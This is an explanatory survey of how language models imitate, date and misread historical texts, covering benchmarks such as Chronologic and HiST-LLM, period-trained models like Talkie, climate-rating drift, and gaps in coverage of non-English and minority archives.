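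The estimated dates for authentic passages clustered in the early twentieth century, and those for GPT-4o's passages clustered in the twenty-first. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of dates have the same distribution. The divergence was 0.310 when GPT-4o saw one example and 0.350 when it saw twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model that the team trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, although its prose made less sense.

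Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on about 2,000 period passages, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002, which meant the dating program could barely distinguish its output from real period text. But the program may have relied on coarse features of style, so the researchers turned to human judges. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand very differently, such as beriberi, which many then blamed on a fungus and doctors now know to be a vitamin deficiency. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of these passages and asked it questions that the remaining passages answered.

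Three experts first judged the answers one at a time. They agreed with one another 79% of the time but found the task very hard. They often had to look up what people knew in 1914, and they had trouble deciding how ethnocentric a writer of the time would plausibly sound. The researchers then showed other experts four answers to the same question, one authentic and three from models, and asked which was authentic.

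| Source of the answer | Share of experts' choices |
|---|---|
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

Experts picked the authentic answers almost twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. They would have picked the two about equally often if the model had written like the period. Without fine-tuning, up to 20% of the models' answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which only someone who knows what came later could write.

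Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that simulating the past reliably might require a model trained on period text from the start. That conclusion was reasonable for models from 2024, but it fitted the results less well by September 2026, when a larger team led by Underwood published *Chronologic*.

### How *Chronologic* scores an answer

The benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers avoided famous authors, whose words models might have memorised, and looked for less common perspectives, such as the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and English-language books published in Madras and Tokyo. To check for memorisation, they asked four models to fill in 60 obscure names removed from passages in some of these books, and none of the 240 attempts was correct.

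The 359 cloze questions ask for a missing phrase or sentence. Another 234 questions test knowledge, inference or the ability to recognise that nobody could have known the answer. The remaining 273 are generation questions, which ask for a short passage or line of dialogue that a particular kind of writer could have produced.

One generation question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. Macaulay, a British official, argued in an 1835 memorandum for teaching Indians in English. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian, would have in a history published in 1922. Basu himself credited Indians, who had set up the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum.

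One of the wrong answers comes from the report of a British government commission in 1882, which says that Macaulay's advocacy settled the matter. The passage is authentic nineteenth-century prose on the right subject, but it gives the colonial government's view. Other wrong answers come from twenty-first-century sources. A model therefore has to work out what this writer would have argued, and can't succeed just by sounding old-fashioned or giving a fair modern assessment of Macaulay.

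The researchers score answers in two ways. Likelihood scoring works only on models that let outsiders see their probabilities, which in practice means downloadable ones. A program calculates how likely the model considers each of the available answers, per token:

score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. If Basu's passage scores higher than all the wrong answers, the model counts as having chosen it.

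In free generation, the model writes its own answer and a version of Claude judges it. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude sees the answer next to an authentic one, without labels, and the answer passes if Claude rates it at least as good. The other 346, including all the generation questions, need a finer scale because an answer can be partly right. For each of these, Claude first compares every pair of existing answers, authentic and wrong, and picks the one that better fits the context. A Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, turns the wins and losses into a strength θ for each answer:

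P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Claude then compares the new answer with all the existing ones to find its strength. For example, one question asks for the view of a US Army engineer in 1861 on whether rifled guns would replace older smooth-bore guns. The two authentic passages had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65. By the formula, even the weaker authentic passage should beat GPT-4o's answer about 95% of the time. GPT-4o wrote that both guns would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and the researchers suspect that it lost points because this phrase showed too much knowledge of the future. An imitation by Claude Opus 5 had a strength of 1.34, just below the weaker authentic passage.

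The last step converts strengths into scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bΔ))

Δ is the answer's strength minus the average strength of the authentic answers to that question. The researchers set a so that an answer with Δ = 0 scores 0.90, or 90 out of 100. They estimated b from wrong answers, partly acceptable answers, and held-back authentic answers scored as if a model had written them. GPT-4o's answer about the guns scored 16.

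### Accurate facts and caricatured voices

These are the main free-generation results. The last column gives the average gap between the date a question called for and the date a trained program assigned to the answer. Positive numbers mean the answers sounded too modern.

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Dating error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | +79.1 |
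| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | +27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | +14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | +6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | +4.0 |
| Talkie-1930 (chat version) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | +12.6 |

The best models now exceed 90% on both cloze and knowledge questions, and they closely match the style of a requested date without fine-tuning. This overturns the 2025 finding that prompting doesn't work, at least for dating. Generation is harder, and the highest-scoring model, GPT-5.6, reached 71.7, while held-out authentic answers average 90.

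The size of that gap depends partly on how the researchers scaled the scores. They set the average for authentic answers at 90 to make the scale comparable with the other columns; otherwise it would have fallen between 33 and 65. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy. Six people compared 90 pairs of answers and agreed with the automatic ranking 69% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. Differences of less than 11 points are not statistically significant, so Kimi K3 and the three newest OpenAI models are effectively tied. The benchmark has no scores for Anthropic's models because Claude was the judge.

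To test how much the description of the writer matters, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions, and its generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The drop shows that the model was using the descriptions, but it still scored higher with the wrong ones than GPT-4.1 did with the right ones. Much of the score must therefore reflect general competence at period writing, so a high score does not guarantee that a model can tell an Indian nationalist from a British commissioner.

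Even the best models' imitations of old prose are still recognisable because they caricature it. Underwood and colleagues found that the models exaggerate the features that differ most from modern norms. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women are implausibly pious. This is a different failure from modernising the past, and students may find it more convincing because it matches how they expect Victorians to sound.

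A model's imitation of an American women's magazine from 1871 illustrates the problem. It described sleeves close at the shoulder, wider at the elbow and finished with lace for "a light and graceful effect". When Claude Opus 5 was asked to identify the imitations in a set of four sentences, it pointed out that this one named no fabric or type of sleeve. The authentic sentence about a dress included the terms piqué, nainsook and Valenciennes lace, because readers needed to know what to ask for in a shop, and it offered no opinion of the effect.

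Models can often detect such faults in their own writing. When the researchers asked reasoning models to choose between an authentic answer and a low-scoring one the models had written, they picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. A historian could therefore ask a model to criticise its own draft before using it. That would catch some pastiche, but the historian would still need authentic texts to compare the draft with.

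### Models trained only on old text

A more radical remedy is to keep modern text out of the training data altogether. Researchers call the resulting models historical, vintage or period-trained. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models for Polish, trained from scratch on text from before 1918.

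If the filtering works, such a model can't repeat a fact or phrase that first appeared after its cutoff date. That makes it useful for questions about what people at the time could foresee. A modern model that explains why war looked likely in 1913 may be relying on training data that records the outbreak of war in 1914. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) call this lookahead bias in *A Language Model from 1913*, and built TypewriterLM to avoid it.

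Talkie has the best likelihood scores in *Chronologic*. It chose the authentic answer for 39.5% of cloze questions, 24.9% of constrained generation questions and 44.0% of knowledge and inference questions. A model with the same design but trained on the modern web scored 18.2%, 13.6% and 34.1%, so training on old text made a large difference. Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model more than five times the size of Talkie, got only 10.8% of the cloze questions right. Modern models can do worse than random guessing on these questions because they assign higher probability to modern-sounding wrong answers than to authentic ones.

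In free generation, a model writing as Basu has to follow a complicated instruction, work out what a nationalist historian would say about Macaulay, and write it. Talkie is small by current standards, has had little training in following instructions, and does not reason at length before it answers. The base version, which only continues text, scored 1.5 on the cloze questions, and the chat version scored 6.3. Even so, the chat version beat GPT-4o on generation questions by 32.9 to 26.0. Likelihood scoring tests whether a model assigns high probability to period wording, which Talkie does, but newer commercial models are far better at working out what to write.

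Talkie's old text is also full of transcription errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally OCRed text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computing on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Vision-language models transcribe more accurately, but the team found that they tended to insert modern facts, which would defeat the purpose of the project. The team is now building its own OCR system.

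Keeping later text out of the training data is also difficult because an old book may have a modern introduction, or a catalogue may give a modern book the wrong date. Talkie's makers filtered for this, but the model still has some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues note that the London model TimeCapsule, trained on text from 1800 to 1875, can still produce the phrase "Digitized by Google". They removed library stamps, web addresses and similar traces from their own texts, but accept that they can't be sure they found them all.

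One way to look for leaks is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of later events:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

If a model has learned nothing from after its cutoff date, its surprise should rise for events after that date. Luo and colleagues report this rise in period-trained models on a set of 2,344 events, while surprise stays fairly flat for the modern model Llama 3.1. The test measures the overall pattern, so a model could pass despite having learned a few facts from after the cutoff.

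Turning a model trained on historical text into a chatbot can introduce modern influences. Talkie's makers began with question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers and finished with artificial conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version spoke in listicles after this process. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, allowing only example answers made up of words from a particular historical passage and basic function words such as "the". Claude Opus still wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, although people checked them.

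A cutoff date also doesn't give a model a fixed position in time. The historian Benjamin Breen tested Talkie for its makers as a volunteer. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he describes asking 100 copies of it what year it was. The median answer was about 1860. In one reply to another question, James Buchanan was the current president and Lincoln was expected to succeed him. Breen calls the model a free-floating index of nineteenth- and early twentieth-century ideas, and warns against using it in place of primary sources. Talkie's training mixes texts from 1930, which can draw on the discovery of penicillin, with texts from 1860, which can't, just as a modern model's training mixes texts from 1930 and 2020.

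### What a model's ignorance can reveal

Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) think that a period-trained model's mistakes can themselves be historical evidence. In *TIMECAPSULE*, they prompted the model with words for things that did not exist by 1875. For "computer", it produced a description of an enlarged right lung full of pus. They explain this as a chain of Victorian associations from computing to calculation, then to statistics of births and deaths, and then to disease.

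There is little evidence for that ingenious explanation. Medical texts make up 7% of the documents in the training data, and a small model given an unfamiliar prompt may simply produce a common type of text. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could have tried made-up words, or run the prompt hundreds of times and counted how often the output mentioned lungs. If "computer" led to mentions of lungs much more often than a nonsense word did, the association would deserve a historian's attention.

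In a small test in the same paper, two English scholars tried to tell ten genuine Victorian passages from ten by TimeCapsule. One identified all ten of the model's passages. The other took four of them for genuine, including a dull paragraph about parish life that the scholar judged "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian".

Both also rejected genuine passages, and 45% of their judgements on these were wrong. One rejected a Dickens extract because it contained "brick-and-mortar", a phrase the scholar thought came from the Amazon era of the 1990s. The authors conclude that generative models have caused a crisis of authenticity, but two readers can't show that, especially since nobody knows how they would have done before such models existed. The Dickens mistake does show that an expert's sense of what sounds modern can be wrong too, which matters to anyone who relies on experts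 to catch anachronisms.

### The objection to Talkie

In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, a July post on Active History, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object to how Talkie's makers built and presented the model. They argue that the team used whatever printed English text was easy to get and has not published a list of its sources. The published record overrepresents white, male and wealthy writers, yet the website advertises Talkie as "an LM from 1930", as if it represented everyone alive at the time.

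In their main example, the critics asked Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. The reply was no, on the grounds that the races should stay separate. Many people in 1930 did think that, but many others, especially Black parents, did not. A reader who takes the reply as what people in general thought in 1930 learns something false about the period, even though the opinion is authentic. The website now hides such replies behind a notice that they may be inappropriate, with a button to show them. The critics would prefer a warning that the content is incomplete and represents a narrow view of the past.

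They also criticise the team for not training the model to avoid bigoted replies, as is common with commercial chatbots. The team had described such training as putting a thumb on the scale, and the critics reply that the choice of texts had already done that. They are right about the texts, but the training could create a new anachronism. A Talkie that politely rejected segregation would attribute to the people who wrote its training texts views that many of them did not hold. Grigorian and Yaghoobian defend leaving prejudice in TimeCapsule for this reason, arguing that scholars of empire and racism need to see it. The proposal for a better warning avoids this problem, because readers would learn whose views they are getting without those views being changed.

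Farr says she raised the problems with the corpus in a meeting with two of Talkie's makers five months before the release, and that they showed little interest. In their own report, published three months before the critique, the makers discuss some of the same problems. They say that Talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and may offend users, and they call adding other languages a high priority, partly to represent more perspectives. According to Willison (2026), Levine also promised in April to publish more about the corpus and to try to share the data or the scripts behind it. None of this answers the complaint about presenting the model as a voice from 1930. Adding languages would broaden the corpus but would not add the views of people who never got into print.

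### Reading old weather reports

Historians more often use models to sort documents than to imitate their authors, and anachronism could also affect this work. Climate historians rate old descriptions of weather on a scale from −3 for a very cold month to +3 for a very warm one, relative to what was normal in that place. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, gave six models 702 quotations from chronicles, newspapers and other records, mostly in German and dating from 1500 to 2000, and compared the models' ratings with those of experts.

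In all six models, the error shifted toward warmth as the quotations became more recent. The shift ranged from 0.13 points a century for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before 1800 the models mostly rated months as too cold, and after 1800 most of them rated months as too warm, so the paper's subtitle, which is about models overestimating historical warmth, describes only the later part of the pattern. Gemini's average error was −0.33 for the sixteenth century and +1.01 for 1900 to 1949. Claude's ratings were slightly too cold overall.

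The year of a quotation explains only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors. The drift hardly matters for a single document, since a model may be wrong by two points for other reasons, but it matters much more for averages. If individual errors are random and typically about 2 points, the error in an average of 400 quotations is about 2/√400 = 0.1 points. Averaging does not reduce bias, so someone who used Gemini to compare the sixteenth century with the early twentieth would find about 1.3 points of warming that came from the model.

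A standard accuracy check could easily miss this. Gemini's ratings and those of a simple word-count program correlated about equally well with the experts' ratings (both about 0.32), but Gemini's average error was 1.72 points, compared with 0.90 for the program. Giving Gemini three similar examples with the correct ratings reduced its error to 1.44. All six models are from 2026 or earlier, and several are small, cheap versions.

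The researchers attribute the drift to a present-day expectation that overrides the text. As evidence, they report that removing explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations barely changed the drift in the four models they retested. This rules out the possibility that the models were simply reading the date. But if a model applied one modern standard to every quotation without inferring its age, we would expect a similar bias in every century, whereas the bias changed direction around 1800.

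The models may have recognised old texts by their spelling, which the researchers had left unchanged, and associated them with harsh winters. If so, they were applying a stereotype of the past, like the one that makes Victorian heroines too pious. The researchers also suggest that weather words may have changed meaning over five centuries. They had chosen the quotations from before and after 1900 in different ways, which could also have contributed to the drift. The drift is well supported, since it appeared in every model, but its cause is still open.

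### Ignorance or reflection

These studies reflect a disagreement about what makes a good model of the past. Grigorian and Yaghoobian want a model that cannot draw on knowledge of the present. They argue that a diarist doesn't know how the war will end, and that a model with that information can only imitate the diarist's ignorance. On this view, a modern chatbot playing a Victorian is like an actor in a costume drama who wears period clothes but expresses present-day attitudes.

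*Chronologic* draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer for a different ideal. Gadamer held that nobody can recover the past free of the present, because interpreters always start from their own assumptions. They understand an old text by bringing its outlook into contact with their own, which he called a fusion of horizons. Underwood and colleagues had already pointed out in 2025 that there are no authentic conversations between a person of 1914 and one of today for a model to imitate. A chatbot needs some information about present-day readers to explain 1914 to them, so a model with no information about the present would do it badly.

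*Chronologic* therefore suggests that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on their own output, rather than from models kept ignorant of the future. The rise in generation scores from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 fits this, since the newer models reason before they answer. But GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6, so it isn't clear that more reasoning will remove the caricature. Spotting a misplaced "thou" also falls far short of what Gadamer had in mind. A historian who reads Basu on Macaulay can ask why it mattered so much in 1922 who brought Western education to India, and why it still matters to the historian. No test described here measures whether a model can ask such questions.

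Some research still requires a model with no knowledge of the future. Underwood and colleagues imagine taking sentences of advice from a 1910 conduct book and using a model to estimate how likely each would have been at different dates, in different countries and in different kinds of writing. This could show when a rule of manners became ordinary, or whether behavior was accepted in novels while conduct books still condemned it. The model's probabilities would have to reflect the writing of each period, and later text would distort them. A period-trained model is the natural choice, but neither Talkie nor any other model they tested was accurate enough.

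## Minority and non-English archives

Talkie's training texts came from people who were published in English before 1931, and general models have a milder version of the same limitation. Records of some people and places are far less likely than others to reach a model, and the model is more likely to misread them when they do. Losses compound at every stage from the writing of a document to the wording of an answer.

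### How exclusion accumulates

Historians use the term "archival silence" for the absence of people or events from the surviving record. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when institutions assemble them into archives, when historians retrieve facts to write narratives, and when a society later decides what was significant.

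Digitisation and language models add more points at which people can be lost from the historical record. For example, a colonial plantation manager's account book may give only a labourer's first name and the number of days worked. If the book survives, the archive may not have the money to photograph it. If it is photographed, software may misread the handwriting. If nobody puts the text online, developers can't train a model on it. Even if the text is online, a search for "plantation workers" may miss an entry that calls them "hands".

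The figures in this table are invented, but they show how quickly such losses compound. Each percentage applies to what is left after the step above it.

| Step | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| The archive has digitised | 40% | 5% |
| Software transcribes usably | 95% | 70% |
| A search finds | 80% | 50% |
| Share that can reach an answer | 30.4% | 1.75% |

The last row is the product of the other three: 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.304 for the first collection, and 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.0175 for the second. If each collection holds 10,000 relevant documents, an assistant can draw on 3,040 from the first and 175 from the second. The second collection therefore supplies about 5% of the documents available to the assistant, although it holds half of the relevant ones.

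Most of this gap comes from digitisation. Perfect transcription would raise collection B's share only from 1.75% to 2.5%, while digitising the same proportion of it as of collection A would raise the share to 14%. Real archives seldom know all three percentages, so they may spend money on the wrong step. The calculation also covers only documents that an archive holds, so it leaves out everything that was never written down or has since been lost.

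Trouillot warned that silences differ and need different remedies. He wrote one chapter about a colonel in the Haitian Revolution, a former slave whom historians had forgotten. The evidence was already in the documents he was studying, and he only had to rearrange it. A good search tool might help with this kind of silence.

The neglect of the revolution as a whole was harder to remedy. Trouillot argued that a successful revolution by enslaved people was unthinkable to Western observers even while it was happening, so their accounts already treated it as insignificant. His chapter on this used no new facts. A model that processed all those accounts without error would still be drawing mostly on the views of people who could not take the revolution seriously.

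### From the search box to the chatbot

Language models extend a change that keyword search began. A historian of Jamaica who wondered whether a strike there had spread to Panama once had to write to archives abroad, or travel to them, to learn whether the question was worth pursuing. In *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable* (2016), the historian Lara Putnam described how full-text search let historians find things without first learning where to look, which made it much easier to follow people and ideas across borders.

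Putnam thought the old inconvenience had done some good, because people who had to spend months in a place learned how it worked. Historians who skip this step make what she called "rookie mistakes". The searchable material at the time was richest for the English-speaking world of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Uneven coverage can produce false patterns as well as gaps. Suppose a historian traces a union organiser through digitised newspapers. The organiser appears in Kingston and New York, where the papers are online, but not in ports where they aren't. The organiser's apparent travels then depend partly on which newspapers libraries have scanned.

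Archival research was also biased before search. Putnam notes that nineteenth-century states built national archives partly to celebrate the nation, and that the cost of research abroad kept historians within national borders. Search also gave historians a partial view of the past, but a better one for many questions.

An archive assistant lowers the barriers further because it can translate sources as well as find them, so a historian who reads no Portuguese can get an answer from Portuguese files. But if every source is an English newspaper, that is fairly obvious from a list of search results and much harder to see in a paragraph of fluent prose. In an article for IH PAN, Jaskulski describes undigitised sources, and those from countries that have digitised little, as "invisible" to the models.

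### What models know about different regions

The best-known test of this is *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues. It tested seven models in August 2024 on questions from the Seshat Global History Databank. The databank holds about 36,000 coded facts on more than 600 past societies, mostly from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Each question asks whether something, such as writing, was present in a society at a given time. The possible answers are present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, where "inferred" means scholars have only indirect evidence.

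The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four kinds of answer. A model that always answered "present" would get 47% of the questions right, but its balanced accuracy would be 25%, the same as random guessing. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 33.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 46.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Region | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
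| Latin America | 49.2% | 43.3% |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% | 41.5% |
| Northern America | 46.3% | 43.4% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| East and South-East Asia | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 41.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 35.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 37.3% |

Both models did worst on sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, but neither did best on Europe. The gap between Europe and sub-Saharan Africa was 1.8 points for GPT-4 Turbo, which is within the margin of error, and 5.2 points for Llama, which exceeds it. Most of the societies in the databank predate European colonisation, so the questions on Northern America are largely about Indigenous societies such as Cahokia, a medieval city near modern St. Louis, rather than the United States.

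The test probably understates the problem. Seshat's researchers worked mostly from publications in English, as Hauser and colleagues acknowledge, so the questions measure whether a model has learned what English-language scholarship reports about Oceania. The scores do not reflect gaps in a model's knowledge of work in Spanish or Chinese, or of a community's oral histories.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compares five history benchmarks and reports that scores fall sharply when the tests move from Western to global subjects, when the questions are new to the models, and when the answers are open-ended. These differences often occur together. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.8% on a widely used set of high-school world history questions but 46.0% on HiST-LLM. Within HiST-LLM, where the format stays the same, its best and worst regions are 11.2 points apart, a substantial gap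 but much smaller than the drop of almost 50 points between the two tests. Most of that drop therefore probably comes from harder questions, and geography explains a smaller part.

These figures do not describe current models. The Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for *HiST-LLM* lists only seven models, and the best of them date from 2024. Results from other tests are mixed. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages* (2025), GPT-4o did well on questions about Lithuanian history in every language tested. Several small models did badly, and they did worse in the Baltic languages, including Lithuanian, than in the Nordic ones. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which introduces a test based on Polish school-leaving exams, cites an earlier benchmark on which models did worse on non-English subjects, including French history, so the disadvantage isn't limited to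 small languages.

### The Chinese imperial examinations

A more recent test covers China's civil service examinations, a subject central to one of the world's largest bodies of historical writing. Chinese governments used these competitive examinations to choose officials for about 1,300 years. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six historians write 400 questions about the system and used them to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models had to explain terms, recall facts (such as how Qing officials searched candidates to prevent cheating), make arguments, and write examination essays under the rules of the time, which included avoiding taboo characters.

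Historians wrote a marking scheme for each question, with an average of 27 criteria. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which ones an answer met. The score is the points earned, less any penalties, as a share of the points available:

score = 100 × max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available)

On terms, facts and arguments, no model reached 30 out of 100 with the standard prompt. Qwen3-235B led with 28.1, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 26.9 and Gemini 3 Pro with 26.7. GPT-5.2 scored 14.1 with extended reasoning and 11.1 without. The models did far better at the period essays, where Qwen3-Max scored 87.1. As with Victorian pastiche, they reproduced the form much better than the facts.

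The results give limited support to Gao and colleagues' conclusion that Chinese models do better and that this shows the importance of training on Chinese text. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the leaders and easily beat the Chinese model Qwen3-Max, which scored 17.7. The model used as the judge was also one of those tested, and it ranked itself second. Its marks correlated well with those of historians (0.77), but that doesn't rule out a bias toward answers like its own.

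The low scores partly reflect a demanding marking scheme, since a correct but brief answer misses many of the 27 points. A prompt asking for professional standards raised Kimi K2's score from 22.8 to 36.1. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test, with access to reference works. They did much better than the models on terms and facts, but the best models were competitive on historical arguments. Nobody has given the same models an equally detailed test on, say, the British civil service, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty is specific to China.

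The clearest sign of exclusion was that retrieval lowered the commercial models' scores. They averaged 20.2 when the researchers supplied passages from a search, compared with 23.8 with the professional prompt alone. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to a severe shortage of good historical texts in the collections they searched, which returned irrelevant fragments. Retrieval can fill gaps in a model's coverage of a subject only if someone has digitised the right sources.

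### Which pages a model can read

A model also has to read the sources. Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CHURRO*, combined 155 collections of transcribed historical pages in 46 groups of related languages, and used them to train a small vision-language model, also called CHURRO. They compared it with other systems by a score related to the character error rate, on which higher is better:

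similarity = 100 × (1 − edits needed / length of the longer text)

These are some of the results, all for models from 2025.

| Language | Type of page | CHURRO | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian | Print | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| Hindi | Print | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| Sanskrit | Print | 93.1 | 89.7 |
| Finnish | Print | 63.2 | 55.3 |
| Chinese | Print | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Catalan | Handwriting | 90.2 | 87.9 |
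| English | Handwriting | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Chinese | Handwriting | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| Hebrew | Handwriting | 42.3 | 30.4 |
| Khmer | Handwriting | 25.7 | 24.6 |
| Sanskrit | Handwriting | 21.5 | 15.8 |

Slovenian, with about two million speakers, came first in print and Finnish came second to last, so the ranking does not follow the size or wealth of the countries where people speak these languages. Script mattered more in handwriting, where four of CHURRO's five weakest languages (Sanskrit, Khmer, Hebrew and Japanese) use non-Latin scripts. The fifth was Portuguese, for which CHURRO had only 12 training pages.

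Printed Chinese's score of 6.2 is more likely due to page layout than to having only six training pages, the reason Semnani and colleagues give. Many of the pages were newspaper spreads with vertical text and irregular article boundaries, and Gemini, which they hadn't trained on any of these pages, scored about the same. Sanskrit scored 93.1 in print but 21.5 in handwriting, which is another reason not to treat any of these scores as a measure of a language. Each score comes from 30 test pages, and a different 30 could give a different result.

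Still, a low score may mean only that nobody has yet supplied enough transcribed pages for training. Training on historical pages raised the score of the model behind CHURRO from 4.8 to 67.4 on Greek handwriting and from 5.0 to 59.6 on Japanese.

Seventeen of the 46 groups had too few pages to be scored, so the published averages leave out the languages with the least material. The collection includes no language native to Africa. Transcriptions of historical Ethiopic handwriting exist, and Semnani and colleagues cite one such dataset as an example of material transcribed in separate pieces. They used such material only where they could rebuild whole pages, which was apparently not possible for Ethiopic. A choice of file format can thus exclude a written tradition more than a thousand years old from a test that developers use to measure progress.

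### One battle in three encyclopaedias

A model's sources can cover even a well-digitised country from only one side. In 1330 the army of Wallachia, in what is now Romania, defeated a Hungarian army at the Battle of Posada. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, collected the 119 citations in the February 2026 versions of the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the battle. Only two of the cited sources appeared in more than one language edition.

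The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro judge which side's account each citation supported. Human annotators checked many of the labels and mostly agreed with them.

| Edition | Supports the Romanian account | Supports the Hungarian account |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Hungarian | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| English | 31.8% | 0% |

Here the Romanian account describes a heroic defence and the Hungarian one a treacherous trap. The other citations were neutral or concerned points in dispute. The model judged each citation by the surrounding article text, so the percentages describe how Wikipedia's editors used the historians, who may themselves have been more balanced. The number of citations is also small, as the English figure of 31.8% is consistent with seven out of 22.

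A system that retrieved only the Romanian article would find many references but little sign that Hungarian historians see the battle differently. It could cite every source correctly, avoid loaded language, and still give only one country's account. A system that used only the English article might be more misleading, because that article had no citations supporting the Hungarian side and readers tend to assume that English Wikipedia is neutral. The Hungarian article would give the fairest idea of the dispute, but someone who consulted only the English edition would not know that.

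Training on all three editions would help, but they may not influence the model equally. What a model learns depends on how often and in what contexts a claim appears in its training data, and English text dominates that data for most large models. A model may therefore reproduce the English version even when someone asks in Hungarian.

Coverage can also change with politics. Creanga and colleagues compared versions of the articles on Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940. The Romanian article consistently gave prominence to Soviet deportations, while the Russian one barely mentioned them until 2024. A model trained in 2020 would have learned almost nothing about the deportations from the Russian article. *Preserving Historical Truth*, a study of 500 contested events from 45 countries, finds that how often medium-sized models give revisionist answers varies by country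 and by how the user asks.

When a model does receive both sides, clear instructions make its summary much more neutral. The researchers supplied conflicting Romanian and Turkish claims about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman camp in 1462. When asked simply to summarise them, a model often chose one side and scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When told to preserve the disagreement and attribute each claim, it scored 1.00. Another model assigned these scores using criteria similar to the instructions in the better prompt, which makes the perfect score less impressive. But even asking the model to write like a peer-reviewed historian produced a score of 0.97. This part of the problem is easy to fix if someone has first found the Turkish sources.

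### Absent, misread or in someone else's words

Suppose a historian asks an assistant why plantation workers in a colony rebelled in 1905. The answer could fail the historian in at least three ways.

The workers' own account may be missing. Perhaps they wrote nothing down, or their petitions are in an archive that has scanned only the governor's letters. Improving the model will not produce those petitions. Someone has to find and digitise them, or look for other evidence, such as songs and family stories.

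The petitions may be available, but in a language the model handles badly. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), every model has its lowest average scores in African languages on a set of general tests that includes translation and reading comprehension. The report finds that these languages are badly underrepresented in Wikipedia and in a large collection of web text used for training, and suggests that this partly explains the low scores.

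Supplying the right document does not always solve this problem. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested how well models check health claims when given the evidence. Gemma 3 27B, a general model from Google, scored about 84 out of 100 in English but 38 in Yoruba, a language of tens of millions of people in West Africa. The test did not use historical documents, but a model that uses Yoruba evidence this poorly is unlikely to do better with a Yoruba petition from 1905. AfriqueQwen-14B, a smaller model adapted to African languages, had a much smaller gap. It scored 79 in Yoruba in the better of its two test conditions, and 92 in English.

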